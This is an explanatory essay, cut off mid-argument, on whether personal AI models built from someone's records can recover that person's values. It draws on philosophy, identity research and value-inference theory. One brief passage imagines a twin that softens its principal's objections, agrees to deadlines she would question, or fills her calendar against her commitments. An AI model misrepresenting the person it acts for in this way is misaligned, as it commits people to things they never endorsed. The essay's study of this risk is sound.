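# Reconstructing a person's values from their memories, dispositions and personal data

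## What is being modelled, and what would count as success

A personal model is a computer system built from one person's data to answer, predict or act as that person would. Researchers also call such systems digital twins, digital replicas, clones or sideloads. Most recent ones run on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous body of text to produce likely continuations of a given text. The data can be almost anything the person has left behind, such as messages, interviews, diaries or survey answers. The original is the person, living or dead, whom the model represents.

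In an early definition, *Mimetic Models* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2022) describes a mimetic model as an algorithm that learns from a specific individual's data in some domain and then simulates that individual in new situations within it. Its most developed cases were chess programs that play like a particular player. Chess is a convenient domain because game records capture every move exactly and the player's goal can be taken for granted. A person's values, meaning what they care about and treat as a reason for choosing, leave a much patchier record. It is an open question whether a model could recover them from that record, and whether it could also hold those values itself, as an agent.

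Ana, a fictional engineer, has left ten years of messages, a two-hour interview about her life, and an office log that shows her working late four evenings in five. Someone builds a personal model from these records to predict whether she would take a promotion that means longer hours. Ana regrets the late evenings. She would enjoy outranking a former classmate but is ashamed of that. She believes she owes her father, who lives alone, a lot of her company, but she visits him about once every two months. If the model predicts that she would take the promotion, it is not obvious what it has got right about her.

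### Memory, disposition, desire, preference, value

*Towards the "Digital Me"* (Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues, 2025) describes a conversational twin designed on the pattern of human memory. It uses the textbook division into episodic memory for events (Ana's first day at the firm), semantic memory for facts (what the promoted job involves) and procedural memory for skills. It also stresses that people reconstruct the past using their present knowledge and assumptions, and may alter the memory as they do so. An archive of Ana's messages therefore differs from her memory. What she typed in 2019 stays as she typed it, while her recollection of that year shifts. The archive also holds much that she has forgotten, and it lacks whatever she remembers but never wrote down.

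A disposition is a standing tendency to think, feel or act in a certain way under certain conditions. The standard example, used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is solubility. A sugar lump that stays dry for ever is still soluble, because it would dissolve if put in water. Much of the mind seems to consist of dispositions. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, gives the example of belief, since believing something is partly being ready to act accordingly when the occasion comes. Ana's late evenings clearly express some disposition, but we can't tell from the log what triggers it. She may stay when a deadline is near, or whenever her manager is still at his desk. Either tendency would produce four late evenings in five, but they suggest different things about how she would fare in the new job.

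Desire is narrower. On the simplest theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. The standard objection is that a woman who tends to stutter would then count as wanting to stutter. On a better version, to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one *believes* likely to bring it about. This version distinguishes Ana's habit of staying late from her desire to outrank her classmate. If she wanted late evenings as such, she would look for ways to get them, but she doesn't, and when a task falls through she goes home gladly. She does want to outrank her classmate, whatever she thinks of that desire. She looks him up, her thoughts return to him, the idea of the senior title pleases her, and she steers toward projects that would put her ahead.

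The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing against another, so its content depends on what the alternatives include. Ana might prefer the promotion to her present job and still prefer her present job to a promotion that takes up every Sunday. She might also have no preference yet. The entry distinguishes incomplete preferences that reflection would settle in exactly one way, those it could settle in several ways, and those it could not settle at all because the person cannot weigh the competing considerations on a common scale. If Ana could reasonably decide either way, a model that answers with a confident "yes" misdescribes her, even if she says yes in the end.

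Ana's commitment to her father is a value, although it rarely shows in her conduct. She cites it when she turns down a weekend away, and she treats a missed visit as a failure rather than a change of plan. Philosophers dispute how far valuing something differs from desiring it. Some hold that judging a thing good is a separate state of mind, which can move a person to act without any prior desire. Others hold that to want something is to believe it good, or at least for it to appear good. If to want something is for it to appear good, Ana's rivalry is something like an illusion that she sees through, because outranking the classmate looks good to her but she judges that it is not. Whichever view is right, a model-builder has to distinguish the habit she regrets, the wish she disowns and the commitment she seldom acts on, using records in which the habit appears constantly and the commitment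 hardly at all.

### How builders make a personal model

The simplest method is to put the person's records into the prompt, the text that a language model reads before it answers. This doesn't change the model itself. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) used this method, giving a commercial model each participant's demographic details, interview transcript and personality scales, and then asking it to respond to advertisements as that participant. Ana's two-hour interview, perhaps twenty thousand words, would easily fit in a prompt.

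Ten years of messages may not fit in the prompt, or may crowd out everything else, so many builders store the records separately and have the system search them at each question, which is called retrieval. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) combined retrieval with prompting to model one of the paper's authors from a decade of personal messages, which is very nearly Ana's case. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the quality of the retriever, the part that does the searching, limits what such a system can do. A search for Ana's messages about promotions will turn up her complaints about pay, but it may well miss the message she wrote to a friend one night about her father's fall, because that message doesn't mention work.

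Training on the person's text changes the model itself. *YNTP-100* (2025) distinguishes methods that leave the language model frozen from methods that update its parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output. Updating them on Ana's messages (fine-tuning) would shift the model's habits of expression toward hers without anyone having to describe those habits. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Mimetic models* recounts an early example, a chatbot of the philosopher Daniel Dennett made with his permission from his published writings and the language model GPT-3. The review mentioned above lists the drawbacks of training, which needs a lot of data about one person, takes more computing, and can fit too closely to the patterns in that data. For example, if most of Ana's messages are to colleagues after eight in the evening, the trained model will resemble Ana as she is with colleagues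 at that hour.

The fourth method is repeated correction. The original talks to the model, marks what is wrong, and adds facts or rules until the answers improve. This is the core of Turchin's procedure in *Sideloading* (2024). Correction can bring in what the other methods can miss, such as how the original feels about her own habits. Ana can read the answer "I'd stay late, I always do" and confirm that it's true, but add that she wishes she didn't. She can also flatter herself, and if she is dead she cannot correct anything. Builders often combine all four methods.

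A personal model is built from what Ana wrote and did, not from a copy of her brain. Uploading, as Turchin describes it, would scan the connections between a person's neurons and the strength of each one. In principle, that would copy whatever in Ana's brain makes her care about her father without anyone having to identify it. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) states that no set of inputs captures a person fully, so every twin loses something. Where the records have gaps, the language model still produces an answer, based on what other people tend to say. Individuation is the degree to which a model captures what sets the original apart from the average person. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues, 2026) defines its subject as a representation of a specific person's cognition and does not claim that it reproduces consciousness or personal identity.

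### Four grades of success

The claim that a model "is like" someone can mean at least four things, ordered roughly from easier to harder: it sounds like the person, it predicts their answers, it tracks their values in situations they never faced, or it is an agent that holds those values.

**Sounding like the person.** In a test built by Wellyanto and colleagues, an interrogator who knows a person chats with that person and an impersonator at the same time, and has to pick the real one. The rules supply a topic, such as how to get a baby elephant off the roof of a skyscraper, and bar questions that would easily expose the impersonator, such as what someone got for a birthday. Ana's model might do well here by copying her punctuation and jokes. That would be limited evidence of success, because *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) separates linguistic expression (word choice, tone,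 syntax) from mindset coherence (opinions, memories, reasoning). A model could tell a friend "ha, ask me after coffee, but obviously yes" in a perfect imitation of Ana, even if it based the "yes" on what ambitious engineers usually say.

**Predicting their answers.** This test compares the model's answer with the one the person gives. McIlroy-Young and colleagues define fidelity this way, as accuracy in matching the target's behaviour. A model can be accurate without capturing the person's reasons. If it always predicts a late evening for Ana, it will be right four times in five. It can also be right about the hard question and still miss her values. Suppose it correctly predicts that she will take the promotion. She accepts because her manager asks her in a corridor and she finds it difficult to refuse him, and within a month she regrets it. Her values, on any reading that gives weight to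 her father, favoured declining or at least bargaining. "Would Ana take it?" can refer to what she would do when asked or to what she cares about, and a model can be perfectly accurate on the first while getting the second wrong. Bonagiri and colleagues give a clinical parallel in which a system correctly predicts that a patient will miss appointments but attributes this to low motivation, when the cause is unreliable transport.

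A model **tracks a person's values in new situations** if its answers change when, and only when, something that matters to the person changes. One can test this by varying Ana's job offer, for example by moving the job to her father's town, or by keeping the longer hours but guaranteeing her Sundays. A model that has picked up her commitment should treat the job in her father's town quite differently from one that leaves her no time to travel, while a model that has learned only that she works a lot will say yes to every version. *Work Agents* (2026) proposes a similar check for professional twins. The builders hold back some real decisions, give the twin comparable information, and see whether it decides as the person did. They also run an assistant that knows only the person's preferences, to find out whether the twin adds anything. The check is sensible for an analyst's judgments about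 evidence, but it works less well for Ana's promotion, because the real decision might be the one she made in the corridor. And if reflection could settle her preference either way, the model should describe the conflict.

**Being an agent that holds the values.** A good biographer could work out what Ana would choose without caring about her father. Similarly, a model might explain accurately, when asked, that Ana wants to keep Sundays for him, but then fill her Sundays with meetings at colleagues' request once it controls her calendar. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a similar case, in which the twin of a team lead called Maya agrees to deadlines that Maya would have questioned and softens objections that she would have stated directly. To hold a value, a model would at least have to act on it when nobody has raised the subject, and give it weight against other aims. Permission to act doesn't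 determine whether a twin holds values, since one with authority to sign contracts may hold none and one that can only offer suggestions might hold some.

Success at one grade does not guarantee success at another. Ana's sister might predict her better than anyone but imitate her badly, and a model could track Ana's values in flat, generic prose. The practical danger comes from convincing imitation. Bonagiri and colleagues point out that it leads others to take the output as the person's own endorsement, even if the person never considered the matter.

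### Who wants them

The grade of success required depends on the use. A company that tests advertisements on simulated customers wants predictions and can tolerate errors about individuals, as long as the errors are not all biased in the same direction. People who want to delegate to a model of themselves need more. McIlroy-Young and colleagues describe such a model as a "force multiplier" that answers more email than its owner could. Imitation and a few facts may be enough for routine replies, but they are plainly not enough for accepting a job. *From Role to Person* (2026) sets a stricter limit, describing a stand-in for an absent colleague that should never impersonate the colleague or commit them to anything.

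Medical proposals focus on what a patient would accept. Bonagiri and colleagues imagine a clinic that tries out treatments on a model of a patient before proposing them to him, and other proposals concern patients who can no longer speak for themselves. Predicting a patient's choices helps in these cases, but a model that represents his fear or exhaustion as his values could do real harm.

Some reconstructions are meant for remembrance. *Recreation of EA pioneer Igor Kiriluk* concerns a Moscow community organiser who died suddenly in 2022. In January 2026 his closest friend dreamed that a language-model version of him existed, and work on one went ahead with his mother's agreement. Wellyanto and colleagues mention the hope that grandchildren might one day ask a dead relative for advice. A good imitation is enough for someone who only wants to hear a familiar turn of phrase, but a grandchild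 who asks whether to take a promotion needs an answer that reflects the relative's values, and nobody is left who could correct it.

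## Whether memories and dispositions fix a person's values

Someone who hopes to recover Ana's values from her messages, her interview and her office log could argue as follows:

1. A person's values consist in their dispositions, with memories supplying the content (the people, promises and projects that the dispositions concern).
2. Those dispositions settle what the person would value in new cases.
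3. A model can have the same dispositions.
4. Therefore, a good enough model recovers the person's values.

On this account, Ana's commitment to her father consists of how she tends to feel, judge and act where he is concerned. Her memories make it a commitment to him in particular, rather than to old men who live alone in general. Her dispositions also already determine whether she would value a job in his town, although nobody has offered her one, and anything with the same dispositions would reach the same answer.

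Premises 1 and 2 are about people, while premise 3 is about machines, and someone could reject premise 3 while accepting the rest. If either premise 1 or premise 2 is false, a builder could copy every disposition Ana has and still miss some of her values. Neither of these two premises concerns evidence, since Ana's dispositions might fix her values completely even if no amount of watching her would reveal them. A theorem about inferring values from behaviour makes this possibility precise.

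### Values as dispositions

In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) refines the rough idea that values are what we are disposed to value. He proposes that they are exactly what we would tend to value under ideal conditions. This theory reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology, which suits someone building a model of a person, because a person's psychology leaves traces in their records.

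The definition doesn't say what it is to value something, which conditions are ideal, or who "we" are, and the theory depends on the answers. He holds that valuing a thing means desiring to desire it, and that conditions are ideal when the person has the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. So Ana would have to imagine a year of the new job in detail, including the Sundays she spends answering email while her father eats alone. The test is whether she would then want to want the job.

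So the dispositions that matter are mostly missing from the office log. The log records what Ana does at eight in the evening, when she is tired and her manager is still at his desk. The disposition Lewis has in mind might never have shown itself, just as a sugar lump that stays dry never dissolves. A model could reproduce all of Ana's everyday reactions and still be wrong about what she would want after imagining the job properly.

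A builder needs only Ana's dispositions, not those of a wider "we". *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value* (Egan 2012) discusses what a dispositional theorist should say if people's dispositions don't converge, and that problem doesn't arise with only one person. But Ana's own dispositions might not converge either. She might want the promotion when she imagines it after a good week at work but not when she imagines it after a visit to her father, even if she imagines it equally vividly both times. That would be a problem for premise 2.

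Lewis's essay comes from a symposium, Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), *Dispositional Theories of Value*. Michael Smith wrote the opening paper, and one complication he discusses that bears on Ana comes from Philippa Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette. A man may know that a letter written in the third person calls for a reply in the third person, and have no inclination to write one. Smith therefore distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. If Ana readily agrees that daughters should visit their fathers, that is a disposition too, but it might only be recognition. Her treating a missed visit as a failure is better evidence that she embraces the norm.

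The other complication is Michael Stocker's observation that tiredness, illness or despair can drain a person's motivation to do what they still judge to be good. Smith treats such states as interference with the connection between judgment and motivation that holds in a rational person. This explains how Ana can value her father's company yet visit him only six times a year. But a builder who may attribute any lapse to interference can make those six visits fit almost any set of values.

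Still, premise 1 looks reasonable if "dispositions" includes how a person would feel and judge after proper consideration, as well as their habits. The part about memories needs separate treatment.

### Losing the memories and losing the character

In *Guardian Angels* (2025), the essayist Gwern proposes training language models to act on behalf of a single person. He defines personal identity as personality, values and preferences, rather than autobiographical memories or even the brain itself. On this view, you are what your brain does, including its desires, hopes, tastes and beliefs, and if a model captures all of that, you can trust it as much as you trust yourself.

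Gwern calls this a pragmatic definition. He adopts it because he thinks no other conception of identity will be competitive in a world with indefinitely many AIs, where identities can easily change. That may be a good reason for an engineer to use it, but it isn't evidence that people's values are independent of their memories. Cases in which illness damages one but not the other are better evidence.

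A person can lose their memories to amnesia and keep their character. The Wall Street Journal described a woman named Edith who had forgotten even her children's names by the end of her Alzheimer's disease, but whose warmth and sweetness seemed to her family more evident than before. An infection in 1985 left the musician Clive Wearing unable to retain anything for more than a few moments, but he greeted his wife with joy each time she came into the room, as though they had been apart for years.

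These people evidently still care about something, so autobiographical memory is not necessary for having values. But Edith's surviving values are fairly general. She may be kind to whoever sits beside her, yet she can't decide to keep a promise she made to her son or worry about whether her daughter has found work, because she no longer knows that she made the promise or that she has a daughter out of work. Wearing can still care about a particular person, his wife, because he recognises her even without memories of their life together.

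A particular commitment, then, seems to require knowledge of its object. Ana could forget every Sunday afternoon she has spent with her father and still value his company, provided she knew that she had a father and that he lived alone. She would need semantic memory but not episodic memory. Gwern also estimates that the main differences between people in personality and moral values take perhaps a few thousand bits to describe. That might be right for traits, but a description of that kind could include the fact that Ana is loyal and would leave out whom she is loyal to. Premise 1 is right that memory has a role, though "memory" should mean knowledge of the relevant people and promises rather than recollection of the past.

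Frontotemporal dementia can do the opposite. In its behavioural form, damage to the front of the brain may make a person dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others' suffering, sometimes while their memory is still largely sound. Suppose this happens to Ana. She can describe her father's fall accurately and in order, but she doesn't pick up when he rings. She still has all the memories that gave her commitment its content, but she has lost the commitment. Her archive hasn't changed, so a model built from it would recover what she valued before she fell ill. No fact about the archive can settle whether those are the right values to recover.

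### What people think makes someone the same person

Psychologists have measured how people react to cases like these. In the first of five studies in *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014), 148 Americans read about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant in 2049 after a car crash. Each participant read one of five versions. In one, Jim thinks and acts as before. In each of the other four, he loses either his ability to recognise objects, his memories of everything before the accident, all his desires, or his moral conscience. Participants then rated the claim that the recipient "is still Jim" from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

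The average rating was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 2.7 when Jim could not recognise objects, and 3.7 both when he had lost his memories and when he had lost his desires. Only the loss of his conscience, at 4.8, took the average past the neutral midpoint of 4. One participant who thought that amnesia mattered explained that a man who had forgotten everything he learned growing up would have a different character. On this account, memory matters mainly because it supports character.

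Three of the other studies used different stories to compare the same kinds of trait. In one, 209 people rated how much a person would change after taking a pill that removed a single trait. In another, 318 people imagined a soul moving to a new body and rated which traits would go with it. In the third, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much various changes would have altered the friend's true self.

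| Imagined change | Scale | Morality | Memories | Desires and preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain transplant | 1–7, higher = less "still Jim" | 4.8 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Pill that removes one trait | 0–100% changed | 60.7 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Soul in a new body | 1–7, higher = trait goes with the soul | 4.73 | 4.21 | 4.14 |
| Friend after forty years | 0–100% change to true self | 62.3 | 36.1 | 31.1 |

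In the remaining study, 118 people repeatedly chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation. They chose each of the ten moral traits more often than any of the ten personality traits. They chose honesty most often, in 89% of trials, and messiness least often, in 6%. *The essential moral self*, a page in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat this research, by Feldman and Wong in 2025, and records it as successful.

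The averages for memory hide large differences. In the pill study, losing cherished memories of time spent with one's parents counted as a 53% change, while losing memories of commuting to work counted as 22%. Losing the ability to recognise loved ones scored 69%, and losing the ability to recognise celebrities scored 19%, though both are the same kind of deficit. Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter because of the relationships they sustain, which fits the role premise 1 gives to memories.

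Strohminger and Nichols (2015) later recruited 248 relatives and friends of real patients through online support groups and surveyed them. Of the patients, 76 had frontotemporal dementia, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 58 had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mostly affects control of movement and so served as a comparison. Most respondents were describing a husband, wife or partner, and most saw the patient every day. They rated the patient's symptoms, how much each of a long list of traits had changed, and how much the patient still seemed to be the same person.

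Respondents found patients with the three diseases about equally impaired in daily life, but their answers on whether they still knew who the patient was differed by disease. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 4.59 for ALS, 3.77 for Alzheimer's and 3.41 for frontotemporal dementia. Strohminger and Nichols then estimated what each symptom contributed while holding the others constant. They used standardised coefficients, which give the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for a change of one standard deviation in the symptom. The coefficient was 0.73 for moral change, 0.15 for language loss and −0.03 for amnesia, which is indistinguishable from zero.

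That analysis does not rule out an effect of memory. It used a single rating of severity to measure memory loss but fifteen ratings to measure moral change, and a cruder measure tends to hide part of a real effect. When the researchers analysed the Alzheimer's patients alone and combined five ratings of memory, the coefficient for memory rose to 0.28, a little over half the coefficient for morality (0.52). It missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.097), but with 114 patients the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The same person also rated, in one sitting, both the patient's morals and whether the patient had become a stranger, and someone who feels abandoned may rate the patient worse on both.

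These results are limited evidence about values, because the participants judged whether someone was still the same person, and people commonly change their values without anyone doubting who they are. At most, the results support the part of premise 1 that ties a person's deepest commitments to character rather than to memories.

These results also fit poorly with Gwern's proposal to include preferences and exclude autobiographical memories. Preferences did not matter clearly more than memories in any of these studies, and they mattered less in the forty-years study. Wanting to be a doctor, a central value in many lives, scored only 36% in the pill study, while empathy scored 64%. Most of the traits that people treat as essential are ones they expect any decent person to have. A personal model has to distinguish one person from another, so it needs the things that these participants thought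 less important.

A further difficulty is that people's beliefs about what someone else values depend on whether they themselves find the behaviour good or bad, according to earlier findings summarised by Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014). *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics* reports that the direction of a change matters as well as its size, and that deterioration disrupts judgments of identity more than improvement does. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathy give moral traits less extra weight, or none. Strohminger (2017) describes the intuition that only some of a person's desires belong to their "true self". Ana's sister would probably count the devotion to their father as the real Ana and the rivalry with the classmate as an aberration. She might be right, but she would be inclined to think so even if she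 were wrong. If a builder relied on relatives to check a model, the relatives could approve one that was nicer than the original person.

All this evidence is also about other people. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that someone who lost all their memories might feel the loss more keenly than their friends did, and that preferences may likewise define us more to ourselves than to others. Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) note that people who cannot remember their experiences may lack a sense of self.

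### Preferences that people construct when asked

Premise 2 is harder to defend. It requires Ana's dispositions to contain, in effect, an answer to questions she has never considered. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments that suggest people often have no such answer and make one up when asked, in a way that depends on the question. They offered people pairs of bets like this one:

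- **The safe bet:** a 99% chance to win $4 and a 1% chance to lose $1. On average it pays 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95.
- **The long shot:** a 33% chance to win $16 and a 67% chance to lose $2. On average it pays 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94.

The two bets in each pair are worth practically the same on average, so a reasonable person might prefer either. Participants first chose between the bets in each pair. Later they considered each bet separately and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If choices and prices both reflect a preference the person already has, anyone who chooses the safe bet should also put a higher price on it. In the first experiment, 127 of the 173 participants put a higher price on the long shot every time they had chosen the safe bet.

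Suppose a participant chooses the safe bet over the long shot but asks $3.80 for the safe bet and $5.50 for the long shot. If those prices are what the bets are worth to her, she should be willing to buy the long shot for $5.50, swap it for the safe bet, which she prefers, and sell the safe bet for $3.80. This would leave her $1.70 poorer with neither bet. Her choice and her two prices therefore can't all reflect one ranking of the bets.

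Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that the two tasks draw attention to different things. When people choose, the chance of winning weighs heavily. When they set a price, they start from the amount they could win, $16, because it is also in dollars, and they don't adjust down enough, so the price ends up higher. In 1973 the two psychologists found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to show that the result came from careless experiments, but it appeared even with their controls.

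Something similar could happen to Ana. If a friend asks which job she would choose, she might name one, but if a recruiter asks what salary would make up for her lost Sundays, she might give a figure that implies she prefers the other. The recruiter's question draws her attention to money. Neither question is obviously the one that reveals what she really values.

Preference reversals still leave a lot of room for settled values. The experimenters used closely matched bets that were new to the participants. Offered a 99% chance of $4 or a 5% chance of $5, hardly anyone would prefer the second under either procedure. Ana would not abandon her father for $500, however anyone phrased the offer. Reversals create a problem for premise 2 when considerations are closely balanced or unfamiliar, and those are the decisions on which people most often want advice.

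### Choices that commitment settles

A defender of premise 2 could reply that reversals are mistakes, and that perhaps Ana's two answers would agree if she thought harder. The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Hard Choices* (2017) and several earlier papers, gives a reason to doubt that more thought would always make them agree.

Suppose that Ana has two offers, the promotion and a duller job in her father's town. She has thought about both at length, and neither seems better to her. If they were exactly equal, a small improvement to either one would make it the better offer. But an extra $500 a year for the promotion would not help Ana decide, so the offers are not equal. Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal.

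If Chang is right, more reflection would not help Ana, because there is no hidden ranking to discover. She can instead commit to being with her father as her reason for choosing, which gives that reason a weight it did not have before. Chang contrasts commitment with drifting, which is taking an option because it is the easiest. The Ana who said yes to her manager in a corridor had drifted. If she had instead committed herself to her father and then moved to his town, she would have made it true that being with him mattered most to her.

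Some philosophers are suspicious of the idea that we can create reasons by an act of will, because it seems to let us justify anything we feel like doing. Chang replies that commitments can create reasons only when our other reasons don't settle the choice, and that they can't override those other reasons. Others explain hard choices differently. Perhaps one of Ana's options really is better and she can't tell which, in which case her choice doesn't threaten premise 2. Or perhaps, as John Broome argues, it is vague which is better, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. That would still threaten premise 2, because there would be no definite answer for a model to recover.

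Gwern nearly concedes this. He insists that modeling an average, unformed set of preferences is not enough, and that the person must develop their ideals so that the model has something worth learning. That seems right, but it means that some of the person's values do not exist yet.

### Experiences that change the person who chooses

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a different problem. Some experiences teach you what something is like when you could not have learned it any other way, as your first taste of durian does. Paul calls such an experience transformative if it also changes what you care about. One of her examples is an offer to become a vampire. All your friends have accepted and love it, but they tell you that you can't understand it until you become one. Her real-life example is having a first child.

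Her argument is about rational decisions. We normally suppose that a sensible person imagines how each option would turn out, considers how much they would value it, and picks the best. They can't do this with a transformative experience, because they don't know beforehand what it will be like and so can't judge how much they would value it. The experience may also change their preferences, which leaves it unclear whether they should base the choice on their earlier preferences or their later ones.

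If Ana's father becomes frail, she may have to decide whether to give up her work to look after him. On Lewis's account, her values depend on what she would be disposed to want after the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with that life. If Paul is right, she could get that acquaintance only by caring for him for years, which might change the dispositions that were supposed to give the answer. At 35 Ana may want to keep her job, but at 45, after ten years as a carer, she may be unable to understand how she ever hesitated. If she had kept the job, she could be just as sure that she chose well. She is disposed to become either person, and her present dispositions don't determine which one's judgment reflects her values now.

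One critic, Elizabeth Harman, argues that testimony from people who have been through an experience can justify a choice about it, even if you can't imagine the experience yourself. Ana has friends who have cared for a parent, and a language model's training data includes accounts from a great many carers. Paul worries that Ana would then be deciding by what usually happens to other people instead of by her own view of her future. This is a practical problem for a personal model, because a prediction based on carers in general is a failure of individuation, however reliable it is on average. The prediction could still be useful to Ana if people with her temperament tend to respond to caring in similar ways, but it would be information about her likely future rather than her present values.

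Richard Pettigrew proposes making decisions by weighing the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves together. Someone still has to set the weights. If Ana has no settled view about how much her 45-year-old self should count, her dispositions don't determine the weights.

### Copying the way a person decides

A defender of the argument has a good reply to all three objections. A person constructs preferences in a characteristic way. If Ana chooses the safe bet but asks a higher price for the long shot, she has a disposition to do that, and a model could have it too. The same goes for how she commits herself in hard choices and how experience changes what she cares about. On this reply, a builder should copy the process that produces Ana's preferences rather than look for a list of them.

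This reply is correct, and it shows that a person can be predicted even if their preferences are constructed. A model of Ana could give one answer to the friend and another to the recruiter, and be accurate both times. But premise 2 was supposed to establish what Ana would value in a new case, and the reply establishes only what she would answer for each way of putting the case to her. To get from her answers to her values, somebody has to decide which way of asking counts. Her dispositions might help, since one could show her both answers and see which she would stand by. Lichtenstein and Slovic did roughly this with a few participants, and some changed an answer while others wouldn't. For those who wouldn't, the accurate finding is that their answers conflict.

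The reply has a problem with hard choices, because predicting a commitment is different from making one. If you know Ana well, you may be able to predict that she will promise her father to come at Christmas. Your prediction doesn't bind her, and he would be wrong to complain if she then made no promise. Similarly, a model might correctly predict that Ana will commit to moving, but until she does, her father's company lacks the extra weight that her commitment would give it. The prediction may also be uncertain. Suppose that small things, such as a phone call that morning, can change her choice, and that she would choose her father's town in 70 of 100 repetitions of the same week. A perfect copy of her dispositions would contain only that 70% chance. If the model then picks one answer and presents it as hers, it has made part of the decision for her.

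A person can be disposed to acquire different values through a transformative experience without holding those values now. Sugar is disposed to turn into caramel when heated, but that doesn't make it brown and bitter beforehand. Likewise, Ana can be disposed to come to love a carer's life without loving it now. A builder who copied this disposition would know how Ana might change, but would still have to decide whether to answer for Ana as she is now or as she could become.

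The reply therefore supports a weaker version of premise 2, that a person's dispositions and circumstances together determine how they would respond, or at least how likely each response is. This is enough to fix a value when circumstances make little difference. If Ana would put her father ahead of a slightly better salary however she was asked, whatever her mood and however long she thought about it, that seems enough to make this one of her values, and a sufficiently good copy of her would share it. If her answer changes with the question, a model of her should reproduce the variation. A builder could check for variation by asking the model to make the choice, to name a price and to advise a friend facing the same decision, and could treat an answer as Ana's value only if it stays the same. Even a consistent answer might reflect what most people would say rather than what Ana values.

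## Why behaviour alone does not determine values

Even if a builder knew exactly what Ana would do in every situation she could face, he still would not know what she values, and collecting more of her messages would not tell him. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that any behaviour fits any set of values if one is free to choose how the person gets from values to behaviour. They also argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem.

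In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer specifies a score and a program learns by trial and error to get as much of it as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer from a person's actions what score they are pursuing. Most methods assume that the person chooses the best action, or usually does and otherwise errs at random. But people's mistakes are often systematic. Under either assumption, someone who always puts off his tax return will appear to want to file late.

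### Policy, reward function and planner

A **policy**, written π, is a function from states to actions that specifies what the person does in each situation. A state includes every relevant fact, such as whether a deadline is near, whether the manager is at his desk and how tired Ana is. She works late four evenings in five because her policy maps most of the states that come up to staying and the rest to going home.

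A **reward function**, R, gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1 for how much the person values doing it there. It is a crude formal model of the person's values, because a commitment and a passing desire can have the same number.

A **planner**, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's intelligence, biases and mistakes. A perfectly rational planner produces the policy that collects the most reward over time, while a procrastinator's planner produces a policy of putting things off. A planner p and a reward function R together explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy.

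The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy, which proves the theorem. Suppose someone claims that Ana values nothing except avoiding her father. Her six visits to him each year don't refute the claim if her planner would produce them whatever she valued.

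Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. The first is that doubling every reward does not change which action is best, which is harmless. The second arises when two reward functions lead to the same best actions in one environment but different ones in another, so observing the person in more environments can resolve it. More observation cannot resolve the ambiguity about the planner, because it remains even in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, where the observer already knows the whole policy.

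A machine with no information about which reward function is Ana's also can't choose a policy that is safe under all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result here from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who studied machines that see only a corrupted version of the reward. The result concerns regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Whatever the machine does, there is some reward function on which its regret is at least half of the worst regret possible, and it can't rule out that this function is Ana's.

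### Three explanations that would fit anyone

Nobody would seriously believe in a planner that ignores what Ana values. The trouble is to say what is wrong with it, given that it predicts her perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three "degenerate" explanations that anyone could write down mechanically from any policy:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** Ana values nothing, and her planner produces her policy regardless.
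- **A greedy planner with a reward for whatever she does.** In each state, the action she actually takes is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. The planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Ana therefore wants exactly what she gets, including the late evenings and the "yes" in the corridor.
- **An anti-greedy planner with the reward reversed.** The action she takes is worth −1 and the others are worth 0, and the planner picks the lowest. Ana hates everything she does and never fails to do it.

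If Ana values nothing, or wants whatever she does, she never makes a mistake. Everything she does is a mistake if her planner is anti-greedy, meaning that it always picks the action she values least. An account that people would find reasonable has to show Ana getting some things right and others wrong.

The greedy explanation is also less strange than it looks, since anyone who infers Ana's values directly from her office log has more or less adopted it. Economists do something similar, with more care, when they infer preferences from purchases by assuming buyers are rational. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this as an approximation that is often good enough, but point out that people can fail to reach an achievable goal without wanting to fail.

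### Why simpler explanations do not help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. Their argument has three steps:

1. Given a planner and a reward function that explain Ana's behaviour, a very short program can recover her policy by running one on the other. So no such explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of her policy.
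2. Given her policy, a very short program can also construct each degenerate explanation. The greedy planner, for example, is just a loop that compares the available actions and keeps the best.
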